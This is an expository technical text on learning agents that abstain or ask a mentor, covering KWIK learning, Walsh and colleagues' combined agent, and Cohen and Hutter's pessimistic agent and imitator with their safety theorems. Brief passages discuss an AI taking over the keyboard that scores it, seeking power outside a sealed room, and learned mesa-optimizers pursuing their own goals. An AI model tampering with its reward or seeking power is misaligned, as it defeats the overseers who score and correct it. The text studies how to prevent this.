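A pessimistic agent relies on its teacher even for things it could easily find out for itself. In a Markov decision process with no special structure, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow with the number of state-action pairs, whereas KWIK-Rmax needs none. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) therefore combines the two approaches. It adapts the model of Sayedi and colleagues, which allows both mistakes and abstentions, to cover noisy observations as well.

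When its predictor abstains, the agent explores, as KWIK-Rmax does. It trusts every prediction, even though some may be wrong. The designer has the predictor abstain on whatever the agent can learn efficiently by itself, such as how often an action succeeds, and guess pessimistically about whatever it can't, such as the setting of the lock.

The teacher still has to know when to step in. If it gave a demonstration whenever the agent did badly, it would interrupt useful exploration. So before each episode, the agent reports how much reward it expects to earn, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if that amount is clearly below what the teacher itself would earn.

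Suppose the teacher earns 10 and the threshold is 9. An agent that expects 7 gets a demonstration. It always picks the policy that looks best in its model, so its model must assign the teacher's policy a value of 7 or less. That policy actually earns 10, so the model is wrong about something the teacher does, and the demonstration will very likely reveal the error. An agent that expects 12 and then earns 4 gets no help, because it will correct its model from its own experience.

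Only mistakes that make the agent undervalue a policy can lead to a demonstration. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the number of such mistakes. They also prove that between demonstrations the agent does much worse than its teacher for only a polynomial number of steps. If the agent can't report its expectations, the teacher can estimate its performance from a series of attempts, but then the agent waits longer for help.

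They compared three agents on a block-stacking task with a penalty of 1 for every step. Each action had a reliable version that worked 80% of the time and an unreliable one that worked 20% of the time. The agents had to learn these probabilities and the conditions under which each action was possible, which were conjunctions of three or four facts. The teacher used the unreliable versions half the time.

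The pure KWIK agent always expected a high reward, so it never got a demonstration and spent a very long time testing possible conditions. The mistake-bound agent learned the conditions from its first demonstration but needed more over several episodes because it wouldn't test the probabilities itself. The combined agent usually needed one demonstration to learn the conditions, then worked out the probabilities alone, faster than the mistake-bound agent. It got a further demonstration only twice in 30 trials.

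The second task was a hunting game with five locations in a row. The agent lost 5 points per step while a monster called the wumpus was alive and earned 2 for picking berries. The teacher was an excellent hunter but ignored the berries. The KWIK agent spent most of its time on unproductive exploration, and the mistake-bound agent learned to hunt but rarely discovered the berries. The combined agent found the berries first. As it learned how hard the wumpus was to kill, its expected reward dropped below the teacher's threshold, and the teacher demonstrated hunting, mostly between episodes 2 and 10. The combined agent ended up both hunting and picking berries, and its average reward overtook the mistake-bound agent's between episodes 5 and 10.

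In both tasks, a failed attempt led to nothing worse than a poor episode. On the high platform, the same protocol would not save the robot if its learner abstained on the untried action. The robot would report an expected reward of 10, and a teacher who could earn only 8 by doing the usual job would see no reason to step in.

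## Two universal-AI agents that ask a mentor

The robot on the platform stepped off because KWIK-Rmax is optimistic about the unknown. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst instead. This can protect it from the fall but also discourages it from exploring, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is worth doing. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* is similarly cautious when copying a person. Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, develops a theory of pessimism for both purposes.

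### Planning for the worst plausible world

The pessimistic agent starts with a countable class of world-models, each with a positive prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Cohen and Hutter write this set as M^β. The agent then follows the policy π that achieves

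max over π of [ min over ν in M^β of V(π, ν) ]

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in world-model ν from the current history onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each policy, the agent finds the model in the set that gives the lowest value, and it picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose the robot on the platform has three world-models. They agree that its usual job pays 0.8 per step but disagree about the untried action. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows:

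| What the untried action does | Posterior weight | Value of the usual job | Value of the untried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to a better job that pays 1 per step | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Takes the robot over the edge | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wastes one step | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

AIXI averages over all the models. It values the untried action at about 0.87 and steps off, because a large chance of a small gain outweighs a smaller chance of losing everything. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent also steps off, since the better-job model alone has more than 80% of the weight. With β = 0.9, its set of models has to include the one with the fall, so the worst case for the untried action is 0 and the robot keeps doing its job.

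Cohen and Hutter adapted this design from an optimistic agent by Sunehag and Hutter, which takes a maximum over its set of models instead of a minimum.

### When the agent asks

The agent also has a countable class of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only when the mentor acts. At each step, it decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights.
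2. It computes X, the value of acting like that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
5. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent takes the action its own policy recommends.

Suppose the robot, with β = 0.9, gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that its mentor would carry on with the usual job and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the mentor would take the untried action. Y is 0.8. If the robot draws the mentor-model that does the usual job, X is also 0.8 and the robot doesn't ask. It can ask only if it draws the other mentor-model together with the better-job model, which has probability 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085. X is then 1, and Z is below the difference of 0.2 with probability 0.1, so the robot asks on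 0.85% of steps. The first time it asks, the mentor does the usual job. This rules out the second hypothesis, and the robot stops asking.

In this example, the mentor never had to warn the robot about the edge. In some other designs, a mentor watches the agent and steps in when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even if the mentor would never carry it out. Their agent relies only on what the mentor does when asked.

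### Matching the mentor with fewer questions

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment μ is one of the agent's world-models, that the mentor's true policy is one of the agent's mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive level. In the true environment, then, the ground below the platform would have to give at least a tiny reward. They do not assume that the environment is a Markov decision process or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

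Under these assumptions, two results hold with probability 1. First, for any margin, however small, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually stays no more than that margin below the value of the mentor's policy. Second, the query probability θ tends to zero. Neither result includes a convergence rate, so there is no limit on how long the agent could take. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bound for agents in environments this general.

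The proof of the first result assumes, for contradiction, that the mentor's policy remains better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The true world-model and the true mentor-model never lose all their weight, so the agent keeps drawing them with at least some fixed probability. Small values of Z also keep occurring. The agent therefore keeps deferring, sometimes for k steps in a row, and collects unlimited data on what happens when the mentor acts for k steps. Any world-model that stays in the top set must predict those steps correctly, so the mentor's advantage must come from rewards after them. This holds for every k, but when k is large enough, discounting makes those later rewards worth less than the margin, which is a contradiction.

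The result about queries follows. Once the mentor's advantage has disappeared, X can exceed Y by at most a shrinking amount, and Z is less and less likely to be smaller than that amount.

Like the PAC-MDP count, the first result measures the agent's performance only from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap would still count as matching its mentor. Avoiding traps therefore needs a separate guarantee.

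Cohen's earlier agents have no guarantee of that kind. They decide when to ask by estimating how much they would learn. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that calculates its expected information gain before each episode, a measure of how far its posterior weights would shift if the mentor took over. It hands over the whole episode with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a maximum of 1. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the expected sum of the squared hand-over probabilities is finite. The agent has a different safety guarantee, which depends on running it in a sealed room. The episode ends when its human operator leaves, so the agent can't raise that episode's reward by changing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues show, under a further assumption, that it will probably end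 up with no incentive to seek power in the outside world. They proposed a later agent, Mentee, as an alternative to agents that must try everything. It extends the information-gain rule to a life without episodes. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, and with a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored until they fell into traps. It has the same two guarantees as the pessimistic agent, on reward and on queries. But when Mentee acts for itself it maximises expected reward, so it could still enter a trap that its mentor always avoided.

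### A guarantee against unprecedented events

The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be any such event, for example a chemical spill. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause E, but if the mentor can be trusted not to, E will probably never happen.

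The designers do not have to describe E to the agent or even think of it. But the theorem requires a richer class of world-models, containing everything a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. E must also be simple enough for a program to detect within slightly tighter limits.

The proof uses a world-model called μ_E, which is identical to the true environment until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. It goes as follows:

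1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, which is c_E.
2. The weight of the true environment is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a fair market, where nobody can expect a profit from buying a share and selling it only if its price has risen c-fold.
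3. The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If the weight of μ_E is greater than that, μ_E must be in the set.
4. With μ_E in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. If another action has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is 0 and the mentor chooses.

By definition, c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by the prior weight of μ, so the denominator of the formula is the prior weight of μ_E. For example, if w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, the denominator is 0.001.

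| β | Guaranteed probability of never causing E |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | None (the formula gives −9) |
| 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The theorem gives no guarantee here even for an agent that is "99% pessimistic". To limit the risk to 1%, the designer has to set 1 − β to a hundredth of the weight of μ_E. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take many actions at the start, since the weight of the true environment could be much higher afterwards.

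Under this guarantee, the designer doesn't have to add up a separate risk for each possible disaster. The proof depends on chance only through how low the weight of the true environment falls. If that weight stays high enough in a run for the agent to avoid a spill, the agent also avoids every other event with an equal or larger c_E.

Consequently, if a program can detect, within the limits, actions that the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action approaches 0 as β approaches 1. Here "never" means with probability exactly 0, so the result does not cover an action that a human mentor might take by accident one time in a million.

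### The coin-flip mentor

A very pessimistic agent does not necessarily just copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4 per step. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the long-run share of heads among the actions taken is greater than one half with probability 1.

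This is because the agent has to match the mentor's expected value from every step onwards, not just on average. If it alternated between heads and tails, it would also average 3/4. But with γ = 0.9, its value just before each tails would be only about 0.737, because the lower reward comes first. To reach 0.75 at every step, it has to choose heads more often than tails.

An observer comparing a fair coin with one slightly biased towards heads will therefore become 99% sure that the coin is not fair. This would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain with the agent.

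The observer reaching 99% is itself an unprecedented event. If β is high enough for the safety theorem to cover it, the two theorems together imply that the mentor very probably makes the decisive choice. The agent's choices can bring the observer close to 99%, and then the mentor, when asked, happens to toss heads. So the guarantee covers the actions the agent takes itself, but not the situations where it hands over control. Designers who rely on the guarantee have to trust the mentor even in situations the mentor would never have reached alone.

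### The price of pessimism

A high β also makes the agent slow to act for itself. Reaching step 1,000, for example, is an unprecedented event, and every action at that step causes it. A world-model in which all reward ends at step 1,000 therefore gives every action a value of 0, and if that model is in the top set, the agent must defer. The model is ruled out only once the step has passed and the rewards have continued. The higher β is, the more models of this kind the set can contain. Cohen and Hutter prove that Y is 0 only finitely many times, but they give no limit on how many.

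In a post presenting Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would almost certainly be less likely to outperform a human. Cohen was also unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

The argument for its usefulness is informal. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain. Cohen and Hutter hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and use such patterns. If they are right, even a very cautious agent could do better than a human mentor in complex environments, but they had not tested this.

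They also suggest that pessimism might discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose people score the agent's work by typing a number on a keyboard. One world-model might predict that reward is whatever number someone types, and another that it depends on how satisfied the people are. Only the first would predict high reward for taking over the keyboard. An agent that averages over models might try it to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this as motivation rather than proof, and say that reassuring arguments need more rigour than worrying ones.

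### Copying a demonstrator

These questions don't apply to the imitator, because it has no reward to maximise. It tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as a demonstrator, and the demonstrator chooses whenever the imitator asks. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so that a driving program, for example, would get a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* drops that assumption, and training never formally ends.

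The imitator has a countable class of demonstrator-models with prior weights, which it updates only after asking. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a model in its top set if

weight of the model ≥ α × total weight of all models ranked at least as high

where α is a small number that the designer chooses. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04. The model with weight 0.06 has 6.25% of the total down to its own rank, which is 0.96, so it is in the set if α is 0.05 but not if α is 0.1. A smaller α means a larger set and a more cautious imitator, though the set never contains more than 1/α models.

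The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

| | Approve | Decline | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If both models assigned probability 1 to the same action, the imitator would take it without asking. If they assigned probability 1 to different actions, both minimums would be 0 and it would always ask. The rule is the same as enumeration if the class is finite, all its models are deterministic with equal prior weights, and α is small enough to keep every surviving model in the set.

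If model A is correct, the analyst approves 80% of the payments that the imitator passes on. The bank therefore approves 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 76% of all payments and declines 24%, compared with 80% and 20% if the analyst handled them all. Suppose that the two models start with equal weights and that α is 0.1. Model B's weight falls below 10% after about 24 answers, or about 120 payments. Model B then drops out of the set, and the imitator copies model A and never asks again.

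The same thing could happen by bad luck if model B were correct. The imitator would then copy the wrong model forever, because it learns only from the answers to its questions. The probability that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most α divided by that model's prior weight, which is 0.1/0.5 = 20% here. With α = 0.001 the risk is at most 0.2%, but the imitator needs about 75 answers instead of 24. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, so the designer has to estimate that weight.

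### The bound on the imitator's queries

The imitator's guarantees require the demonstrator's true policy to be in the class. Let θ_t be the query probability at step t, |A| the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true policy. Then

E[ θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where E stands for the expected value. Unlike the pessimistic agent's results, this gives a finite number, although a finite sum of cubes does not rule out infinitely many queries.

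The cube arises because the imitator observes the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ. A Bayesian predictor that observes every outcome has bounded total error. The proof extends this to all the models in the top set, bounding the expected sum of their squared disagreements on the observed data. For the imitator, the disagreement is θ itself, so each step contributes θ² with probability θ, and the proof bounds the expected sum of θ × θ², or θ³.

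For the two models of the analyst, with α = 0.1, the bound is 2 × 1,000 × 60 = 120,000. If model A is correct, the imitator typically has a 0.2 probability of asking on each of about 120 payments, and the cubes of these probabilities add up to about 1. The paper says its authors found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

The imitator also made few queries in a simulation in the same paper. An employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three clients. Each request has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the employee says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. That gives 3^12 (531,441) possible models of the employee. A client quits if the choices become clear evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. Over 32,768 steps, of which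 about 12,300 involved a request, the imitator asked about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the theorem's limit for this example would be about 2 × 10^50, so it explains very little of that success.

The imitator's queries become rare, but they can still come when they are needed. Suppose one model matches the demonstrator exactly for a million steps and then predicts a disastrous action. Data from those steps cannot count against it. As long as the true model is also in the top set, the two models then disagree. The disastrous action gets the lower of their probabilities, which is 0, and the imitator asks. The demonstrator's answer rules out the false model. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the research, presents this as a defence against mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that pursue their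 own goals.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

One wrong action can change everything that follows, so the imitator's last theorem compares whole sequences of events, not just individual actions. It assumes that the environment and the demonstrator are fair, meaning that they respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

Let B be any event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Let D be the event that B happens and the true model is in the top set at every step. Write s for the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities. Then the probability of D with the imitator in charge is at most

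t²s / [ log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)) ]³

This limit goes to 0 as p does, but very slowly. For the analyst's two models, s is 120,000. Over 1,000 payments, the limit falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^−2,142. For any event more likely than that, including every ordinary accident, the theorem gives no useful limit.

The inequality behind the theorem is much more encouraging. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Queries add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the total probability of an action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would have been with the demonstrator in charge. In the bank example, the probability of declining a payment rose from 20% to 24%, exactly 1.2 times as much. If θ were 0.2 for ten steps and 0 afterwards, no event could become more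 than 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as likely, so a one-in-a-million accident would have a probability of at most about six in a million.

The proof can't guarantee this in general because it limits queries only on average over all runs. The runs in which B happens might be the ones in which the imitator keeps asking for much longer than usual, and the rarer B is, the less the average limits queries in those runs.

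These difficulties disappear for an event that the demonstrator would never cause, since any multiple of 0 is 0. The imitator can't cause such an event while the true model is in its top set. Unlike the pessimistic agent, it also tends to preserve the demonstrator's habits. If the coin-flip mentor were its demonstrator, it would approach an even split between heads and tails and never learn to prefer the option with the higher reward.

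## Which hypotheses the learner can entertain

The KWIK algorithms with proven bounds mostly learn a function of the current input alone. For the bar's owner, that input is tonight's guest list, and for the agent with three paths, it is the numbers attached to an edge. The hypothesis class is either finite, like the 90 hypotheses about ten patrons, or described by finitely many unknown numbers, like the weights of a linear function. According to the Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction*, which considers using KWIK to predict people's answers to questions, it is hard to prove KWIK-learnability for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

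The pessimistic agent and the imitator use models of whole histories. One model of the bank's analyst might be that she approves 80% of a merchant's payments until the third complaint and 20% after that. The KWIK definition allows an input to be a whole history, but memorization would then be useless, because a longer history is always a new input. Cohen and Hutter describe an approach for weak agents in simple environments that amounts to memorization. The agent takes only actions it has already seen a mentor take from the current state. In a complex environment it would hardly ever see the same state twice, and if the environment changes, an action that was once safe may no longer be safe.

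Both agents accept any countable class of models, meaning one whose members can be put in a list. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives the example of all programs that compute a policy, with the prior weight halving for each extra bit of program length. This class is very large, but it does not contain every KWIK class. Linear functions, for example, can have any real numbers as weights, and the real numbers cannot be listed, so a countable class must leave out most linear functions.

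| | KWIK learner | Pessimistic agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | A function of the current input | How observations and rewards follow from the history, and what the mentor does | What the demonstrator does after each history |
| Usual class | Finite, or described by finitely many numbers | Any countable class, though the safety theorem needs a rich one | Any countable class |
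| What the class must contain | The target function | The true environment and the mentor's policy | The demonstrator's policy |
| What can be arbitrary | The order of the inputs | Nothing outside the two classes | The environment |

The last row shows that the imitator is closer to KWIK than the pessimistic agent is. The imitator never has to predict the environment, so the same theorem covers a friendly environment and one that always creates the most awkward situation for it. The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee also covers a hostile environment, but only if that environment is among its world-models, and the guarantee is weaker if that world-model has a low prior weight.

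Learning over such general classes can take too much computation to be practical. Cohen and Hutter can't guarantee that their agent's posterior can be computed in a reasonable time, and they call the agent tractable only for very simple classes. The imitator is computable if its models are programs that run in linear time, but it still has to weigh a vast number of them. Enumerating a large finite class raises a milder form of the same problem. The Bayesian KWIK learner of Lattimore and colleagues needs time proportional to the number of models in every round, which is practical for a thousand models but not for 2^100.

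### The imitator as an enumeration algorithm

To see why the imitator's rule can reduce to enumeration, suppose the manager of the bar with ten patrons hires a bouncer on exactly those evenings when there would otherwise be a fight, and the imitator has to learn when to hire one. It has N = 90 deterministic models of the manager, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker, and gives each a prior weight of 1/90. The definitions in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* then have these consequences:

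1. A model that fails to predict one of the manager's decisions gets a weight of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of all the others by the same factor, so if n models survive, each has a weight of 1/n.
2. For the lowest-ranked survivor, the total weight of all models ranked at least as high is 1, so it is in the top set if 1/n ≥ α. If α is at most 1/N, every survivor is always in the set.
3. If the survivors agree on an action, the imitator takes it. If they disagree, it asks with probability 1.
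4. Each of the manager's answers eliminates at least one survivor, so the imitator asks at most N − 1 times, or 89 times here.

This is the enumeration algorithm, with the history as the input and the manager's action as the output. The imitator takes only actions that the manager would have taken. Its actions affect which histories arise, but enumeration's bound holds for every sequence of inputs.

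The equivalence fails at a higher threshold. With α = 0.02, the survivor ranked m-th has weight 1/n and the survivors down to that rank have total weight m/n, so it is in the set only if m is at most 50. The imitator therefore begins by ignoring 40 of the 90 models, and since the weights are equal, an arbitrary tie-break decides which 40. When the other 50 agree, it acts without asking, even if the true model is among those it ignores.

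The paper's general theorems are too weak to recover the result for α = 1/90. They limit the risk of losing the true model to α divided by that model's prior weight. Here that limit is 1, which guarantees nothing, even though the true model can't leave the top set. The theorems are weaker because they also have to cover demonstrators who act partly at random, for whom the true model can lose weight through bad luck.

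### A class with no KWIK bound

Suppose the bank numbers its cards 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and at most one of them is stolen. The class contains the hypothesis that no card is stolen and, for each number i, the hypothesis that card i is stolen. This class is countable, and a learner that is allowed to guess can learn it with at most one mistake.

As with finitely many cards, a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every new card. If no card is stolen and new cards keep arriving, it never stops abstaining, so no KWIK bound exists.

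Allowing a small probability of failure, δ, doesn't help. Suppose a randomised learner abstained at most 100 times whenever no card was stolen. If the bank showed it 10,000 different cards, its average probability of abstaining on a card would be at most 1%, so for at least one card the probability would be 1% or less. If that card is the stolen one, the learner sees the same things before reaching it as it would if no card were stolen, so it misses the fraud with a probability of at least 99%.

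A Bayesian learner can avoid this by ignoring improbable hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis that no card is stolen has a prior weight of 1/2, and the hypothesis about card i has a weight of 2^−(i+1), which is 1/4 for card 1, 1/8 for card 2, and so on. The learner ignores every hypothesis with less than a thousandth of the leading hypothesis's weight and abstains when the rest disagree. It therefore considers the hypothesis about card 9, which has 1/512 of the leading weight, but ignores the one about card 10, which has 1/1,024.

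| Truth | Total prior weight | Most questions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card is stolen | 0.5 | 9 | None |
| One of cards 1 to 9 is stolen | About 0.499 | 9 | None |
| Card 10 or a later card is stolen | About 0.001 | 9 | Approves the stolen card every time |

The learner now asks at most nine times, whatever the truth is. But it is wrong for infinitely many possible truths, although their total prior weight is only about 0.001. If card 12 is stolen, the learner approves it without asking, gets no correction, and approves it again.

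The imitator's rule differs slightly because it compares a model's weight with the total weight of all models ranked at least as high, rather than with the leader's alone. Suppose it copies an analyst who declines only the stolen card, and α is 0.001. It starts by considering only cards 1 to 8. It adds card 9 once the total has fallen enough, for example after an answer rules out card 1. It never adds card 10. The imitator also asks at most nine times, but it misses card 9 if that card is stolen and arrives first.

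The theorem on the top set gives a weaker guarantee when the true model is less probable. It limits the risk of losing the true model to 0.4% if card 1 is stolen, 6.4% for card 5 and 51% for card 8. From card 9 onwards the limit is above 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A KWIK bound, where one exists, is the same for every hypothesis in the class.

The shape of the prior matters too. Suppose card i instead has weight 1/(2i(i + 1)), which falls much more slowly and also adds up to 1/2 over all the cards. With the same threshold of a thousandth of the leading weight, the learner may ask about the first 31 cards, and it is still wrong for truths with a total weight of about 1.6%. It would have to consider the first 499 cards to reduce that to 0.1%.

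The 0.1% reflects the designer's beliefs about which card is stolen. It is the real chance of an error only if thieves choose cards with the probabilities the designer assumed. A thief who knew the prior would steal card 10. KWIK's guarantee must hold against this kind of opponent, which is why KWIK fails on this class.

### Prior weight in place of class size

The same method works for any countable class. Prior weights add up to 1, so some finite set of hypotheses has at least 99.9% of the weight. A learner that ignores the rest has only finitely many hypotheses to distinguish. The difficulty of learning then depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis rather than the size of the class.

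Lattimore and colleagues make this exact for their KWIK learner. For a countable class, their limit on total disagreement is of the order of

(1/w) × (entropy of the prior + ln(1/wδ))

where w is the prior weight of the true model, and the entropy measures how widely the prior spreads its weight. With K equally weighted models, 1/w is K and the entropy is ln K, so the formula gives the same order as before, K ln(K/δ). With unequal weights, the learner needs to know w in order to decide which models to exclude, although it doesn't know which model is true. Lattimore and colleagues suggest either assuming a low value and accepting more abstentions, or letting the assumed value fall slowly over time, for example as 1/√t. They leave the analysis of such a scheme to future work.

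A Bayesian learner that always predicts depends much less on the prior. Its expected total error is at most ln(1/w), by a classic theorem of Solomonoff, where w is the prior weight of the true model. If w is one in a million, this bound is about 14. The corresponding factor for a learner that has to know when its predictions are accurate is 1/w, which is a million. The example with a million payment limits showed the same kind of gap between mistakes and abstentions. A learner can predict well once most of its weight is on good models, but before it can rely on a prediction, it also has to rule out the less probable models that disagree.

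The imitator's limit on queries grows even faster as the true model's prior weight, w, shrinks. The limit contains 1/w and α⁻³, and α has to be smaller than w for the other theorems to apply, so the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If the true model has a tenth of the prior weight, the limit is ten thousand times as high. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* acknowledges this as a weakness and leaves open whether a better rate is possible.

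As with the pessimistic agent, it may help to let the demonstrator take the first few hundred actions. If half of the models, by weight, confidently predict the wrong action at some step, seeing the demonstrator's action roughly doubles the true model's weight. But if one model is wrong only at step 1, another only at step 2, and so on, each action rules out a single model and the true model gains very little weight. If the bank's cards arrive in order of decreasing probability, they behave like this after the first few, which carry most of the weight.

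The prior is partly arbitrary. If it favours short programs, a model's prior weight depends on the programming language, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* finds no clear standard for choosing one. A KWIK learner for linear functions doesn't have this problem. Without noise, it abstains at most d times whatever the d coefficients are, even if writing them down takes a thousand digits. In a class of programs, a linear function with such coefficients would usually have a tiny prior weight, and the imitator's α would have to be even smaller.

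### When the truth is not in the class

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the learner's class contains the true function. Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it doesn't need this assumption. Szita and Szepesvári define an agnostic version of KWIK in which the learner's class may only approximate the true function. They show that an agent whose model learner is efficient in this new sense is still an efficient reinforcement learner, but that learning can be substantially slower, even in simple problems.

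The map with three paths helps explain the slowdown. The agent subtracted one observed cost from another to get a cost of 2 for an edge with the list [0, 1, 1]. Suppose the true costs can differ from a linear function by up to 0.5. The two observed costs and the cost of the new edge may then each be off by 0.5, so the prediction of 2 could be wrong by 1.5. Crossing the same edges again wouldn't help, because this error is the same every time and doesn't average out as noise does.

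The errors can also grow. Suppose the agent has crossed edges with the lists [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0.1, 0]. If the function is exactly linear, ten times the difference between their costs gives the cost of [0, 1, 0]. With an approximation error of 0.5, that calculation could be wrong by 10.5, so the learner has to abstain on some lists that it can build from earlier ones, or accept less accurate predictions. It also can't guarantee predictions within an arbitrarily small ε of the truth, because even the best function in its class may be further away than that. The accuracy requirement therefore has to allow for the approximation error.

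The approximation error an agent can tolerate depends on the problem. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, study agents that learn the value of each action in each state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. In an environment without randomness, their algorithm finds the best policy efficiently if the approximation error is at most of the order of ρ/√D, where ρ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions and D is the Eluder dimension, roughly the largest number of inputs that can each be informative after all the earlier ones. If ρ is 1 and D is 100, the hypothesis class must contain a function within about 0.1 of the true values. Together with an earlier lower bound, this result shows that no algorithm can in general tolerate a much larger error and still learn from a polynomial number of samples.

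Another approach replaces realizability with an assumption about exploration. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can find a near-optimal policy if some model in its class fits the training data well and the designer supplies a good exploration distribution. Someone therefore has to know roughly which situations are worth exploring, which is the kind of knowledge a mentor provides.

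Cohen and Hutter deal with the problem by using the class of all semicomputable world-models, which includes every environment a computer could simulate. They consider this class large enough to make realizability an innocuous assumption. But any version that a real computer could run would need a much smaller class, and pessimism cannot protect an agent from a danger that is missing from all its models. If the robot on the platform had no model of the fall, the model with the better job would have about 97% of the weight. With β = 0.9, the robot would then consider only that model and step off.

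The imitator can be just as confident and wrong. Suppose it has two models, one in which the analyst approves 80% of payments and one in which the analyst approves 60%, but the analyst actually approves 70%. If the models start with equal weights and α is 0.1, the imitator typically drops one of them after a few dozen answers, and each is about equally likely to be dropped. It then approves either 80% or 60% of payments and never asks again. A noisy union of the same two predictions has the same problem, because both are 0.1 from the truth and their squared errors grow at the same average rate.

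*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* says that realizability is often infeasible, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. It suggests, without proving it, that if the closest model in the class would rarely cause some bad event, the imitator would probably rarely cause it either. The requirement in *reliable prediction* is weaker. One hypothesis must be good compared with what the learner itself could compute, and the learner's predictions must be close to that hypothesis's, whether or not they are close to the truth.

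### What a teacher's answer reveals

KWIK's guarantee depends on labels that are correct, at least on average, so the analyst who supplies them has to find out whether each payment was fraudulent. If she wrongly labels every payment from one country as fraud, the guarantee no longer applies, and the learner may well learn her prejudice and repeat it with confidence.

When the imitator asks about the same payment, the analyst only has to approve or decline it. Her decision cannot be a wrong label, because the imitator is trying to learn her policy. If she declines every payment from one country, a perfect imitator does the same, and every theorem about it still holds. The imitator can learn from an analyst who never discovers which payments were fraudulent, but it cannot distinguish her good decisions from her bad ones.

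This difference comes from the choice of target. Enumeration works equally well whether the outputs are facts about payments or an analyst's decisions, so the imitator could reproduce it. *reliable prediction* applies KWIK to human answers. Its example works much like a noisy union of 100 experts, each of which gives a probability for the person's answer to a question. The person's answer is the correct label by definition, so an accurate learner predicts what the person will say even when the person is mistaken.

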